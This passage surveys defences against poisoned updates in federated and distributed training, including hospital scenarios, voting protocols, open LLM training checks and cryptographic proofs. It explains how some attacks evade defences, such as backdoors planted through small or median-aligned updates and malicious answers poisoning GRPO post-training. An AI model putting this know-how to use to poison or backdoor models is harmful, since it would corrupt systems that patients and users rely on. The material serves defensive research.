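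Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing gives all the standard rules an error of the lowest possible order. But the constants in the proof are large, so the theorem improves on a rule's own bound only when fewer than a ninth of the participants are attackers. Hospitals facing 20% attackers therefore get no better guarantee from it. The experiments are more encouraging. They tested five attacks on models trained on MNIST, with four attackers among 17 participants and very different data at each participant. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent under the attack that hurt it most. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

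| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, which makes all the methods look better. Mixing also wasn't the best choice against every attack. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing.

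### How many participants could an attacker control?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker controls a fifth or a quarter of the participants. In a system that trains on a million phones, a fifth would be 200,000. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2021) questioned how realistic the research was for production systems and considered attackers who control only a few participants. Zhang and colleagues objected that this leaves the effect of larger groups unclear.

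How easily an attacker could control a fifth of the participants depends on the system. With ten hospitals, one supplier with access to two of them would be enough. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of attackers from five to 24 out of 50 participants in a test on MNIST, accuracy fell by between 15% and 35%, depending on the attack. For backdoors and other targeted attacks, ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but the attacks' success rate rose by between about 4% and 37%.

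### Comparing the rules on the same tests

Most papers that propose these rules use their own test conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers have therefore built shared test software, such as *ByzFL* (2025). The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and level of heterogeneity. The table below gives average percentages for some of the defences. The two middle columns show accuracy when attackers forge updates. The last column shows how often targeted data poisoning, mostly backdoors, produced the answer the attacker wanted, so lower is better.

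| Defence | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 59.8 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 46.3 |
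| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 17.6 |

FLTrust was the best defence against forged updates, but backdoors still worked against it almost half the time on CIFAR-10. An update that plants a backdoor also trains the model on the ordinary task, so it can point in nearly the same direction as the server's own update. Krum stopped most backdoors but was no better than plain averaging against forged updates on MNIST. DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the updates that are most extreme in that direction, did fairly well in all three columns.

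Bucketing did worse than no defence. The benchmark combined it only with Krum, the rule that restricts bucketing the most, so this result is weak evidence of how bucketing performs with the geometric median. When participants' data differed, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy against forged updates, and the next best defence around 66%. FLTrust had an advantage because the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the participants' data.

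Adding privacy protection can undo the benefit of a robust aggregation rule. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tested this with attackers making up 25% of participants. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.84 without an attack, and a trimmed mean raised it to 0.767. Adding random noise to hide individual patients' contributions lowered accuracy to about 0.65 again, because the noise disturbed the ordering of values that trimming depends on.

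### Tests on real groups of hospitals

Most benchmarks divide a standard dataset artificially among 20 to 100 participants. Malkani instead tested eight rules on medical data divided as hospitals and regions hold it: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions, and images of skin lesions from six centres. Across 54,214 training runs, every participant took a turn as the attacker. All the models were linear, so a deep network might behave differently.

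Such small groups rule out some defences. With four hospitals and one attacker, Krum needs a fifth hospital, and the trimmed mean is the same as the median. With two attackers among four, none of the robust rules has a guarantee. Bucketing is impossible with four hospitals, and with six it leaves only three buckets.

Both small and large hospitals lost influence. In the heart-disease data, the smallest hospital, with 30 patients, had the most unusual updates and kept only 49% to 66% of its normal influence under the unweighted rules. In the skin data, the largest centre was the outlier. The median and the geometric median cut its influence to less than half, and average accuracy without any attack fell from 49.6% to about 44%. Krum, which used one centre's update at a time, reached only 23.2%. Clipping barely lowered accuracy, to 49.4%.

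The largest skin centre held more than half of the training images. When it attacked, the unweighted rules lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy. Malkani repeated the training without that centre and found that losing its honest data accounted for 7.5 to 10.4 points of the drop, and the malicious updates for only 2.3 to 3.8. The rules had mostly worked against the attack, but they couldn't make up for the lost data.

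Weighting hospitals by their number of records is much more dangerous. The same centre held 53.4% of the images, so a weighted median always returned its update and ignored the other five. Those five would have lost at most 0.7 points on their own patients if they had left. When the big centre turned malicious, accuracy under the weighted median fell to around 12%, close to random guessing. Malkani's tests assume that hospitals report their sizes truthfully. If H10 inflated its scan count tenfold, as in the earlier example, it would have more than half of the weight and would control the classifier under a weighted median.

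## How do participants vote on updates, with or without a central server?

With the rules above, whoever combines the updates decides which ones count. If the hospitals voted instead, they could test the model on their own scans and might not need a trusted server. Many proposals for such votes use a blockchain, an append-only log that many machines maintain jointly. These proposals often fail to distinguish agreeing on what each hospital submitted from agreeing that it is harmless.

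### Agreeing on what H10 sent

When there is no server, a Byzantine agreement protocol keeps the hospitals' models from drifting apart if H10 sends different updates to different hospitals. The participants exchange messages until all the honest ones hold the same record, even if some participants lie or stay silent. A blockchain maintains this kind of agreement on a growing list of entries.

The usual requirement is n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of participants and f the number of malicious ones, so ten hospitals can withstand three. Messages can arrive late and three hospitals may never answer, so each hospital has to act after hearing from seven, counting itself. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. At least one of those four is honest and tells both groups the same thing. If four hospitals were malicious, each hospital would have to act after hearing from six. Two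 groups of six may share only two members, and both could be lying. (The limit is looser if participants sign their messages and every message arrives on time.)

The same limit applies when the hospitals average their updates without a server. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* that this kind of training is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement, in which honest participants must end up with nearly the same list of numbers, close to the average of their own. Their trimmed-mean protocol needs n ≥ 3f + 1, the minimum for any protocol. Another has a better guarantee on how close the result is to the honest average, but it needs n ≥ 6f + 1, so ten hospitals could withstand only one attacker.

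Agreement of this kind doesn't stop poisoning. If H9 sends the same backdoored update to everyone, the protocol succeeds and all ten hospitals hold identical copies of the backdoored update. A vote on whether the update is harmful has a different threshold. If honest hospitals always judged correctly, they would only need to outnumber the malicious ones, so a group of ten could withstand four malicious hospitals. But honest hospitals make mistakes, which lowers the number of malicious hospitals the group can withstand.

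### Testing the new model on everyone's data

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, keep the server but let participants vote on the model it produces. In their main configuration, each round works like this:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model. It needs only their sum, so the method works with secure aggregation.
2. The server picks ten participants at random and sends them the candidate and the last 21 models that passed the vote.
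3. Each voter runs all these models on its own labelled data. For each class, it measures how often a model misses members of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other inputs to it.
4. The voter calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. It objects if the latest change is more of an outlier than recent ones were.
5. If at least q voters object, the server discards the candidate and goes back to the previous model.

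Suppose the share of tumours that the classifier misses at H3 has been falling by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a round, and then rises by three points. H3 objects to the update, even though it has never seen the attacker's trigger. The method relies on backdoors having such side effects, and on the attacker not knowing the honest participants' data well enough to avoid causing them.

The number of objections required, q, has to satisfy

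m < q ≤ n − m

where n is the number of voters and m the number of malicious ones. If q were m or less, the malicious voters could get a clean model rejected. If it were more than n − m, the honest voters couldn't reject a poisoned model without help. For ten hospitals with two malicious ones, any q from 3 to 8 works, provided the honest hospitals all judge correctly.

In the experiments, up to half of the voters misjudged a poisoned model. If four of the eight honest hospitals miss the poison, only four object, so q has to be 3 or 4. Andreina and colleagues calculate from this error rate that ten voters can include at most three malicious ones. But that calculation leaves out honest voters who object to a clean model by mistake. A stricter condition in the same paper includes them, and no value of q satisfies it if half of the honest voters can misjudge clean models as well as poisoned ones.

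The tests split the CIFAR-10 image dataset among 100 participants and the FEMNIST dataset of handwritten character images among 3,550. The attacker took over the model in a single round with one oversized update. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. With q set to 5, the voters caught every poisoned model and rejected 2–3% of clean ones on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server alone ran the same test on its small share of the data, it also caught every poisoned model but rejected 11–19% of clean ones on CIFAR-10. Each run contained only three poisoned updates, so the detection rates are based on few cases.

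The results depended heavily on how many earlier models the voters compared. They missed every poisoned model on FEMNIST when that number was cut by about half, and between 20% and 60% on CIFAR-10 when it was increased by about half. An attacker who knew the method and tuned its updates to pass the vote on its own data did little better than one who didn't. The voters missed about 11% of these tuned updates under one of three ways of dividing the data and none under the other two.

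Andreina and colleagues designed this test for backdoors triggered by natural features, such as the striped background. They only conjecture that other tests could catch other kinds. The white-square backdoor would pass if it left error rates on ordinary scans unchanged, because the eight honest hospitals would have no reason to object. A rejection also discards the honest updates from that round. H9 and H10 take part in every round, so they could stop training by sending easily detected poisoned updates each time, and secure aggregation would hide who sent them.

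### A shared judge

The method of Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, has no server, and participants vote on each update separately:

1. Whoever requests the training supplies an initial model and a clean public dataset.
2. Each participant trains the model on part of the public data and records statistics about the gradients, such as their mean and range. It summarises these as 45 numbers, repeats the process several times, and uses the results to train a judge, a small program that recognises unusual sets of numbers.
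3. All participants test all the judges on the rest of the public data and pass or fail each one. They encrypt their votes and add them up without decrypting them individually. The judge with the most passes wins.
4. Each participant trains on its private data and posts its model to a blockchain.
5. Every participant runs every posted model on the public test data, calculates the 45 numbers and gives them to the winning judge.
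6. The participants vote according to the judge's results, and average the models that get more than half of the votes.

In the last step, all honest participants apply the same judge to the same model and data, so their votes aren't independent and should agree. The vote prevents a minority from changing the result by lying, but if the judge misses an attack, every honest participant votes for the poisoned model.

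Participants elect the judge by testing candidates only on clean data, so a judge that approves everything would get a perfect score. An attacker could submit such a judge and at least tie with those from honest participants.

Carney and colleagues tested the system on telling cats from dogs, with 50 to 150 participants. A quarter of them had relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. In most of the later stages of training, the judge caught 95–100% of the malicious updates. The F1 score, which combines the share of malicious updates caught with the share of rejections that were correct, was mostly 70–75%. These figures imply that about four in ten rejected updates were honest. The finished model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of participants malicious, but they don't say how plain averaging would have done. They tested only label flipping attacks.

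### Votes that others can check

A hospital can also lie when it votes, for example by rejecting a rival's good updates. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, address this by making validators, the participants who judge an update, publish the figures behind their votes. A round goes like this:

1. Each participant trains and measures the length of its update separately for each layer of the network. It signs and publishes these lengths and a hash of the update, but not the update itself.
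2. Once everyone has published, each participant sends its update to four to six validators. The hash of the previous block in the blockchain determines who they are, so nobody can choose their own. Because the hashes are already fixed, an attacker can't adapt its update to the ones it now sees.
3. A validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds, including its own. It rejects an update if at least two of the layers are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median length. It also rejects an update whose direction has a cosine below −0.1 with the median direction, which means an angle of more than about 96°.
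4. The validator publishes its vote with the length ratios and the cosine.
5. The participants count the votes, giving more weight to validators with better reputations, and average the accepted updates.

Anyone can recompute the ratios from the published lengths and catch a validator that lies about them. Checking the cosine requires the updates themselves, so a participant whose update failed can challenge the vote and force the validator to disclose them. Participants permanently expel a validator if its published figures contradict its vote or the updates. A rejected update is weaker evidence of misconduct because an honest hospital with unusual patients may send one, so rejection lowers the sender's reputation and can lead to a temporary suspension.

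A small committee can contain a larger share of attackers than the whole group. Suppose each hospital validates the updates of four others chosen at random. H1 compares each of its four updates with the other three and its own. About one time in six, those four include updates from both attackers, H9 and H10, which then make up half of the updates H1 compares the other two with.

### When the malicious updates fit in best

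Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue in nine classes, with 20 participants, four of them malicious. They compared it with two earlier blockchain designs. In VBFL, validators retrain each update on their own data and vote based on the change in accuracy. In LBFL, a committee briefly retrains each update and also considers how much data and training the sender claims to have used.

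Two of the attacks were crude. One added random noise to the update, and the other reversed its direction by flipping its sign. The other three attacks used the honest updates, which the researchers gave the attacker in full, although PoCQ itself would not. These were the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max and Fang. Min-Max moves an update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Fang optimises the update against a copy of the defence. The table shows the percentages of malicious and honest updates that each design excluded when participants had different mixtures of classes.

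| Attack | PoCQ: malicious | PoCQ: honest | VBFL: malicious | VBFL: honest | LBFL: malicious | LBFL: honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.5 | – | 10.4 | – | 80.8 |
| Noise | 93.0 | 0.3 | 51.1 | 4.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 |
| Sign flip | 91.0 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 7.8 | 92.3 | 79.1 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 72.6 |
| Min-Max | 5.0 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 7.8 | 96.4 | 77.8 |
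| Fang | 7.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 75.8 |

PoCQ caught nearly all of the crude attacks but almost none of the others. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, malicious updates aligned more closely with the validators' median direction than honest updates did (mean cosine 0.692 versus 0.226). The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves only slightly away from it, whereas each honest update also reflects the quirks of one participant's data. A stricter threshold would therefore reject typical honest updates before typical malicious ones.

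LBFL excluded 73–81% of honest updates, even though Abed and colleagues had relaxed its settings as far as they could while still letting it train. On average over the five attacks, it excluded 77% of honest updates but only 58% of malicious ones. Across six runs, one for each attack and one with no attack, its final models averaged 71.0% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging with no defence, 76.1% for VBFL and 76.8% for PoCQ.

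When all participants had similar data, VBFL did worse at detection. It excluded 32–43% of honest updates under attack and caught none of the noisy updates, because retraining on representative data repaired the damage before the validators measured it. PoCQ excluded less than 1% of honest updates but still missed nearly all of the updates made with *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max. The choice of defence made little difference to accuracy, with PoCQ averaging 78.2% and every other method except Krum within about a point of it.

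With four attackers among 20 participants, the attacks that PoCQ missed did little damage to accuracy. With varied data, its model reached 76.7% accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*, compared with 77.6% without an attack. But none of the five attacks plants a backdoor, and Baruch and colleagues showed that *A Little Is Enough* can plant one without reducing accuracy.

Abed and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their further claim that noise too weak for PoCQ to detect is too weak to matter. With the weakest noise, PoCQ caught 2% of malicious updates and accuracy was 74.7%, almost three points below the result without an attack. With the strongest noise, it caught all of them and accuracy was 77.2%.

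### Lying validators and attackers in the majority

Publishing the figures behind the votes worked well against lying validators. In separate tests, three, six and nine of the 20 participants rejected every update they judged. PoCQ expelled all of these dishonest validators and no honest participants, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%.

Combining two attacks was more damaging. Six participants lied in their votes while four others sent updates poisoned with the Fang attack. PoCQ expelled the six liars but none of the poisoners, and it suspended four honest participants. That left ten of the original 20 participants active, including the four poisoners, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

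PoCQ failed when half of the participants flipped the signs of their updates. With eight attackers among 20, accuracy was still 77.6%, although the system rejected 11% of honest updates. With ten attackers, it rejected 96% of honest updates and accuracy dropped to 13.2%. The attackers' updates all pointed in the same direction, so the reversed direction became the consensus. VBFL and LBFL also failed with ten attackers. Noise did much less harm, even from 11 attackers, because random updates don't point in a common direction.

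### What open language-model projects check

Some projects now train language models on computers whose owners they don't know. In 2025, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, described how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion parameters in this way. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Outside contributors ran the model to write the answers, while the company's own machines did the training. Trusted validators checked the contributors' work in several ways:

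- **The model:** contributors submit a TOPLOC proof, a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values taken every 32 tokens. The validator feeds the finished answer through the correct model and compares the values, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because different processors give slightly different values.
- **The sampling:** the validator checks that the answer didn't stop early and that the model's probabilities for its tokens look normal. An answer written by a smaller model contains too many improbable tokens.
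- **The problems:** a fixed formula chooses each contributor's problems, so nobody can pick the easy ones.
- **The scores:** reported scores have to fall within set limits.

If a file fails, the contributor pays a penalty and has to leave. These checks mostly establish that a contributor did the assigned work, not that the result is good to learn from. For instance, a score of 1 for a wrong answer is within the limits, and the checks Jaghouar and colleagues list don't include recomputing the score.

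A correct answer can also be harmful. If a contributor solves a maths problem but adds a false medical claim to the explanation, a program that checks only the final number will give full marks, and training will make the model more likely to produce both the answer and the claim. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) demonstrated attacks on GRPO that needed only malicious answers. It also tested two defences, which were checking how probable the model finds the answer and having another language model read it. These stopped up to 100% of most types of attack, except flooding the system with very long answers, which are hard to distinguish from useful long ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned human preference labels because it doesn't use any, but the paper assumes that a trusted operator runs the training.

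Other projects let outsiders compute the updates themselves. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced a system called Gauntlet and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, and the system paid participants for useful updates. In each round, validators took a sample of updates and calculated

score = L(w) − L(w + βΔ)

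where L is the loss on a small random batch of text, w the current parameters, Δ the participant's update and β a small scaling factor. A positive score means the update improves the model. The validators repeated the calculation on text they had assigned to that participant. If the update didn't usually help more on the assigned text than on other text, the participant had probably skipped the work or copied someone else's update. The system then averaged the updates of the 15 participants with the best records.

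Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. Two earlier internet-wide projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had admitted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* reports 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. Any sabotage was therefore too weak to ruin the model, but a backdoor might not lower the score.

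Gauntlet measures an update's usefulness, which comes closer to testing for harm than checking the computation does. But it measures usefulness on ordinary text, so an update that improves ordinary predictions and also plants a backdoor can score well. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some malicious behaviour may go undetected and that one huge update could do damage before the sender's score falls. To limit that damage, the system rescales updates so that none can dominate. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, a single validator, the one with the largest deposit at stake, chose the list of top participants.

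Checking that participants used the right data doesn't help if the data is already poisoned. Participants in *Covenant-72B* download prepared web text. If that text contains poisoned pages, honest participants will train on them and pass the assigned-data test. The hospitals couldn't use that test, because it requires the validator to have a copy of each participant's training data.

### Time, traffic and privacy

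| Design | Extra work | Who sees individual updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BaFFLe | About 200 MB of earlier models for each voter | Nobody, with secure aggregation |
| FIDELIS | Every participant tests every update | All participants |
| PoCQ | About 0.3 seconds per participant per round | Four to six validators, more after a challenge |
| Gauntlet | Validators measure the loss before and after sampled updates | All participants |
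| INTELLECT-2 | Answers take about 1% longer to write, and checking usually takes under a minute | Contributors send answers, not updates |

PoCQ is fast because it doesn't retrain anything. Its validation step takes 125 milliseconds per validator per round, compared with 253 for LBFL and 1,530 for VBFL. Checking all the signatures takes 171 milliseconds. Altogether, the protocol makes each round about 8% longer, compared with 45% for VBFL.

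Some designs have to run many more tests as the group grows or handle much more data as the model grows. In FIDELIS, ten hospitals would run 100 tests per round, but 150 participants would run 22,500. Carney and colleagues suggest letting smaller groups do the checking. BaFFLe's 200 MB figure assumes models of about 10 MB each, and Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could cut it to 20 MB. For a model the size of *Covenant-72B*, stored at two bytes per parameter, 21 earlier versions would take up about three terabytes.

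Exposing updates is a serious problem for the hospitals because updates can reveal patients' scans, though it does little harm when everyone trains on public web text. With PoCQ, each hospital would send its update to about half of the others in every round. A challenge would expose more, because the validator has to disclose its own update and the ones it used for comparison, even if the hospitals that sent them did nothing wrong.

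## Can contributions be checked when they must stay private?

Most of the checks above compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server to protect patients' scans. If H9 sends −9 where the honest hospitals send about 1, the server sees only a total that is too low. BaFFLe avoids the problem by having the hospitals test the combined model, but this test can't identify whose update spoiled it. Cryptographic methods can check each update while keeping it hidden.

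### How masks cancel in the sum

Suppose H1, H2 and H3 want the server to learn only the sum of their updates for one parameter. The updates, rounded to whole numbers, are 3, 5 and 1. The hospitals calculate modulo 100, which means adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99.

1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. H1 and H2 pick 47, H1 and H3 pick 20, and H2 and H3 pick 85.
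2. Within each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
3. H1 sends 3 + 47 + 20 = 70. H2 sends 5 − 47 + 85 = 43. H3 sends 1 − 20 − 85 = −104, which becomes 96.
4. The server adds 70, 43 and 96 to get 209, which becomes 9. This is the sum of 3, 5 and 1.

Because the masks are random, the 70 from H1 could correspond to any update. Privacy still depends on having enough honest participants. If H2 and H3 both colluded with the server, they could subtract their own updates from the sum and recover H1's.

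If H3 loses its connection before sending anything, the masks 20 and 85 no longer cancel. In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017, the server can remove the uncancelled masks using information the other participants hold about them. But that protocol protects only privacy. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues point out in *RoFL* (2021) that a malicious participant can use inconsistent masks and turn the result into an arbitrary number.

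### Calculating on numbers nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation, which SafeNet uses to count votes, can also add up updates. H1 splits its 3 into random-looking shares of 41, 90 and 72, which add up to 3 modulo 100, and sends one to each of three servers. H2 does the same with its 5, using shares of 12, 60 and 33. Each server adds its two shares modulo 100, which gives 53, 50 and 5, and these add up to 8 modulo 100. The servers can add shares without exchanging messages, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, and checking whether one update is longer than another takes many multiplications.

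The servers could therefore run any aggregation rule on hidden updates, if they had enough time. A system called BREA runs Multi-Krum in a similar way, but the participants do the calculations. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simpler check and reports that BREA took 5.2 times as long with 100 participants and 18.5 times as long with 250. BREA also reveals the distance between every pair of updates.

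*SLVR* (2025) uses secure computation for two other tests. One compares the length of each hidden update with a multiple of the median length. The other checks whether the update makes the model more or less accurate on other participants' private data, much as BaFFLe's voters test the combined model. The hospitals could judge H9's update on its own without seeing it or showing H9 their scans.

Secure computation works only if the server operators don't pool their shares. Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to arrange this, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. The hospitals could run the servers themselves, but they would have to choose the operators before knowing which hospitals are compromised.

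### Proving that a hidden update is small

With a single server, each participant can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about its update. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

Such proofs often start from a commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it, like the salted hashes used in lineage records. In one common kind, H1 commits to the value w by publishing

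c = gʷhʳ

where r is a random number that H1 keeps secret, and g and h are public values from a mathematical system in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from gʷ to w. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. The server can therefore add up updates it can't read.

H1 can prove that w lies between 0 and 255 by showing that w is the sum of eight digits times their binary place values, and that each digit is 0 or 1. A value of 300 needs nine digits, so no valid proof exists for it.

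RoFL adds such proofs to secure aggregation:

1. Each participant reports the length of its update. The server sets the limit at, for example, 1.5 times the median, which a minority of liars can't move far.
2. Each participant rounds its parameters to whole numbers and sends a commitment to each one, using masks that cancel in the sum.
3. It proves either that every parameter is within a limit or that the whole update is no longer than the limit.
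4. The server checks the proofs, discards any update that fails and adds up the rest.

A proof that an update's length is within a limit also has to show that each parameter is within a limit. The length is calculated from the sum of the squared parameters, and in modular arithmetic one enormous parameter could make that sum wrap around to a small number.

Checking every parameter is slow, so the server can check a random sample, which it picks after the participants have committed. If 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of roughly 3,700 will miss all of them about once in 100 million times, however large the model is. Sampling works for limits on single parameters but not for a limit on the total length, because a participant can break that limit with one unchecked parameter. The table shows the time per round in seconds with 48 participants.

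| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | All parameters checked | Random sample checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 122 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small model | 62,000 | 2 | 251 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, larger model | 273,000 | 21 | 2,216 (estimate) | 131 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,386 (estimate) | 1,114 |

Sampling doesn't reduce the traffic, which is about 25 times that of secure aggregation alone. The largest model here has under a million parameters, so these figures don't show that the method is practical for a modern language model.

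RoFL can also detect masks that don't cancel, but the server then has to abandon the round and try again with other participants. With only ten hospitals, H9 could use this to block training indefinitely.

### Participants who check one another's proofs

EIFFeL removes bad updates without abandoning the round. It can enforce any public test built from additions and multiplications, such as a limit on the update's length or a minimum similarity to an update computed on public data. Each participant splits its update, and a proof that it passes the test, into shares for the other participants, who check the proof together under the server's supervision.

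The sharing method also lets ten hospitals withstand two attackers who lie about the result, but not three. To share a number, H1 draws a random parabola whose value at zero is that number and gives each of the other nine hospitals one point on it. It takes three points to fix a parabola, so H9 and H10 learn nothing about the number from their two. When the nine hospitals report their results, which lie on a similar curve, the true curve passes through at least seven of the nine points. A false curve can pass through at most two honest points and two forged ones. With three attackers, H1 would need a cubic curve to keep the number secret, and a false cubic could match six points, as many as the true one.

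Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested EIFFeL with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. A round took 2.4 seconds for handwritten digits, and each participant transferred 13 MB. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 20.5 seconds and 132 MB. The researchers reached these figures by compressing the updates heavily, from 273,000 numbers to 10,000 for CIFAR-10, which reduced accuracy by about 7%. The overhead grows with the square of the number of participants. EIFFeL also can't run Krum or the median, because these compare the hidden updates with one another, while each EIFFeL test checks one update against public values.

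Later systems mainly reduce the overhead. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three rounds of messages to compute one sum, whereas the best earlier system with the same protection needed nine to 13 for 1,000 participants. Armadillo was up to 8.9 times faster overall, although each participant had to do about 1.6 times as much computation. The tests assumed that at most 5% of participants were malicious, far fewer than the hospitals' 20%. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants scale their updates to a standard length and commit to the original length separately, with an optional proof that the scaled numbers are within bounds. It also suggests a type of group signature that would expose anyone who submits twice in the same round.

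These systems require different amounts of trust in the server. EIFFeL keeps updates private even from a server that breaks the protocol, but relies on the server to exclude bad updates. RoFL claims the same privacy protection, but Ma and colleagues object that nobody has proved this for the protocol with its size proofs included. Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can.

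### A small update can still be poisoned

A limit on the size of updates helps against forged ones. In the earlier example, the honest hospitals each sent +0.10, and H9 and H10 reversed the result by sending −1.40 each. With a limit of 0.15, they can send at most −0.15 each, and the average is +0.05. That is close to the +0.06 that resulted when they trained normally on falsified labels, which no size limit can prevent.

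How well a limit stops backdoors depends on the images the attacker targets. Lycklama and colleagues let an attacker control one of 30 or 40 participants in every round, with the limit set at 1.5 times the median length. Backdoors aimed at common images, such as ordinary sevens, worked less than 10% of the time. But a backdoor that made the model read European-style sevens as ones succeeded half the time after 75 rounds. One that made the model label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds. Few honest participants had such images, so their updates did little to correct the model.

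Adding a trigger to a common image can make it rare. When the researchers added a pattern of pixels to common images, the backdoor's success rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on CIFAR-10. The white square on the tumour scans has the same effect. Lycklama and colleagues still consider size limits worthwhile, because the limits stop an attacker from taking over a model in a single round, and few attackers could take part in every round of a system with millions of phones. However, H9 and H10 can take part in every round, because all ten hospitals do.

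### Holding a hospital to the data it used

A limit on updates also leaves no evidence of the data used to compute them. If the classifier later misreads a scan, H9 could give investigators a cleaned-up copy of its dataset. A commitment prevents this because H9 commits to its 10,000 scans and labels before training, and any dataset it hands over later must match that commitment.

Cerebro, a platform from 2021, uses this idea for models that organisations train together by secure multi-party computation. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes how each party commits to its dataset and checks the others' commitments before the encrypted training starts. All parties receive the finished model. If something looks wrong, they can start an audit. Each party then supplies its data again, and the system checks it against the commitment before running the auditor's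 program. The data stay encrypted throughout.

The audit alone can't show whether the original dataset was malicious. Liao and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that treated ruler markings as a sign of melanoma because most of the photographs of malignant lesions contained a ruler. Someone looking through the photographs might notice this, but encrypted training prevents anyone from seeing them, and it would also hide a white square in the corner of H9's scans.

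Cerebro also audits only one party's dataset at a time, and needs a separate commitment for every number in it, as Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, point out. Their own system, Arc, extends the commitments to the model and its predictions:

1. Before training, each hospital commits to its data, and the servers check that the data they received match.
2. After training, the servers commit to the model and to the random choices made in training. The servers and the hospitals sign all the commitments, which together form a receipt.
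3. When a clinic submits a scan, it gets back the prediction and a longer receipt that also covers the scan and the prediction.
4. If the clinic later disputes the prediction, it presents the receipt. The hospitals and the model's owner supply their data and model again, and the servers check everything against the commitments.
5. The servers run an approved audit program on the encrypted data. It might look for the training records that most influenced the prediction, for example.

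If H9 supplies different data or refuses to take part, the protocol identifies it. The clinic can request audits only of predictions it received, which limits its use of audits to probe other hospitals' data.

### How Arc checks a dataset quickly

An obvious way to check the data is to hash them again inside the encrypted computation, but that is very slow. Arc treats the dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the data are 3 and 5, the polynomial is

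g(z) = 3z + 5z²

and H9 publishes a short commitment to it. For the check, the servers pick a random point, such as z = 10, and calculate g(10) from their shares, which takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. H9 must then prove that the polynomial it committed to has the same value there, 530. If it has changed the data to 3 and 6, the servers get 630 and the proof fails. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so with a huge range of points to choose from, a cheat has practically no chance. H9 also adds a secret random number to the result so that the 530 doesn't leak information.

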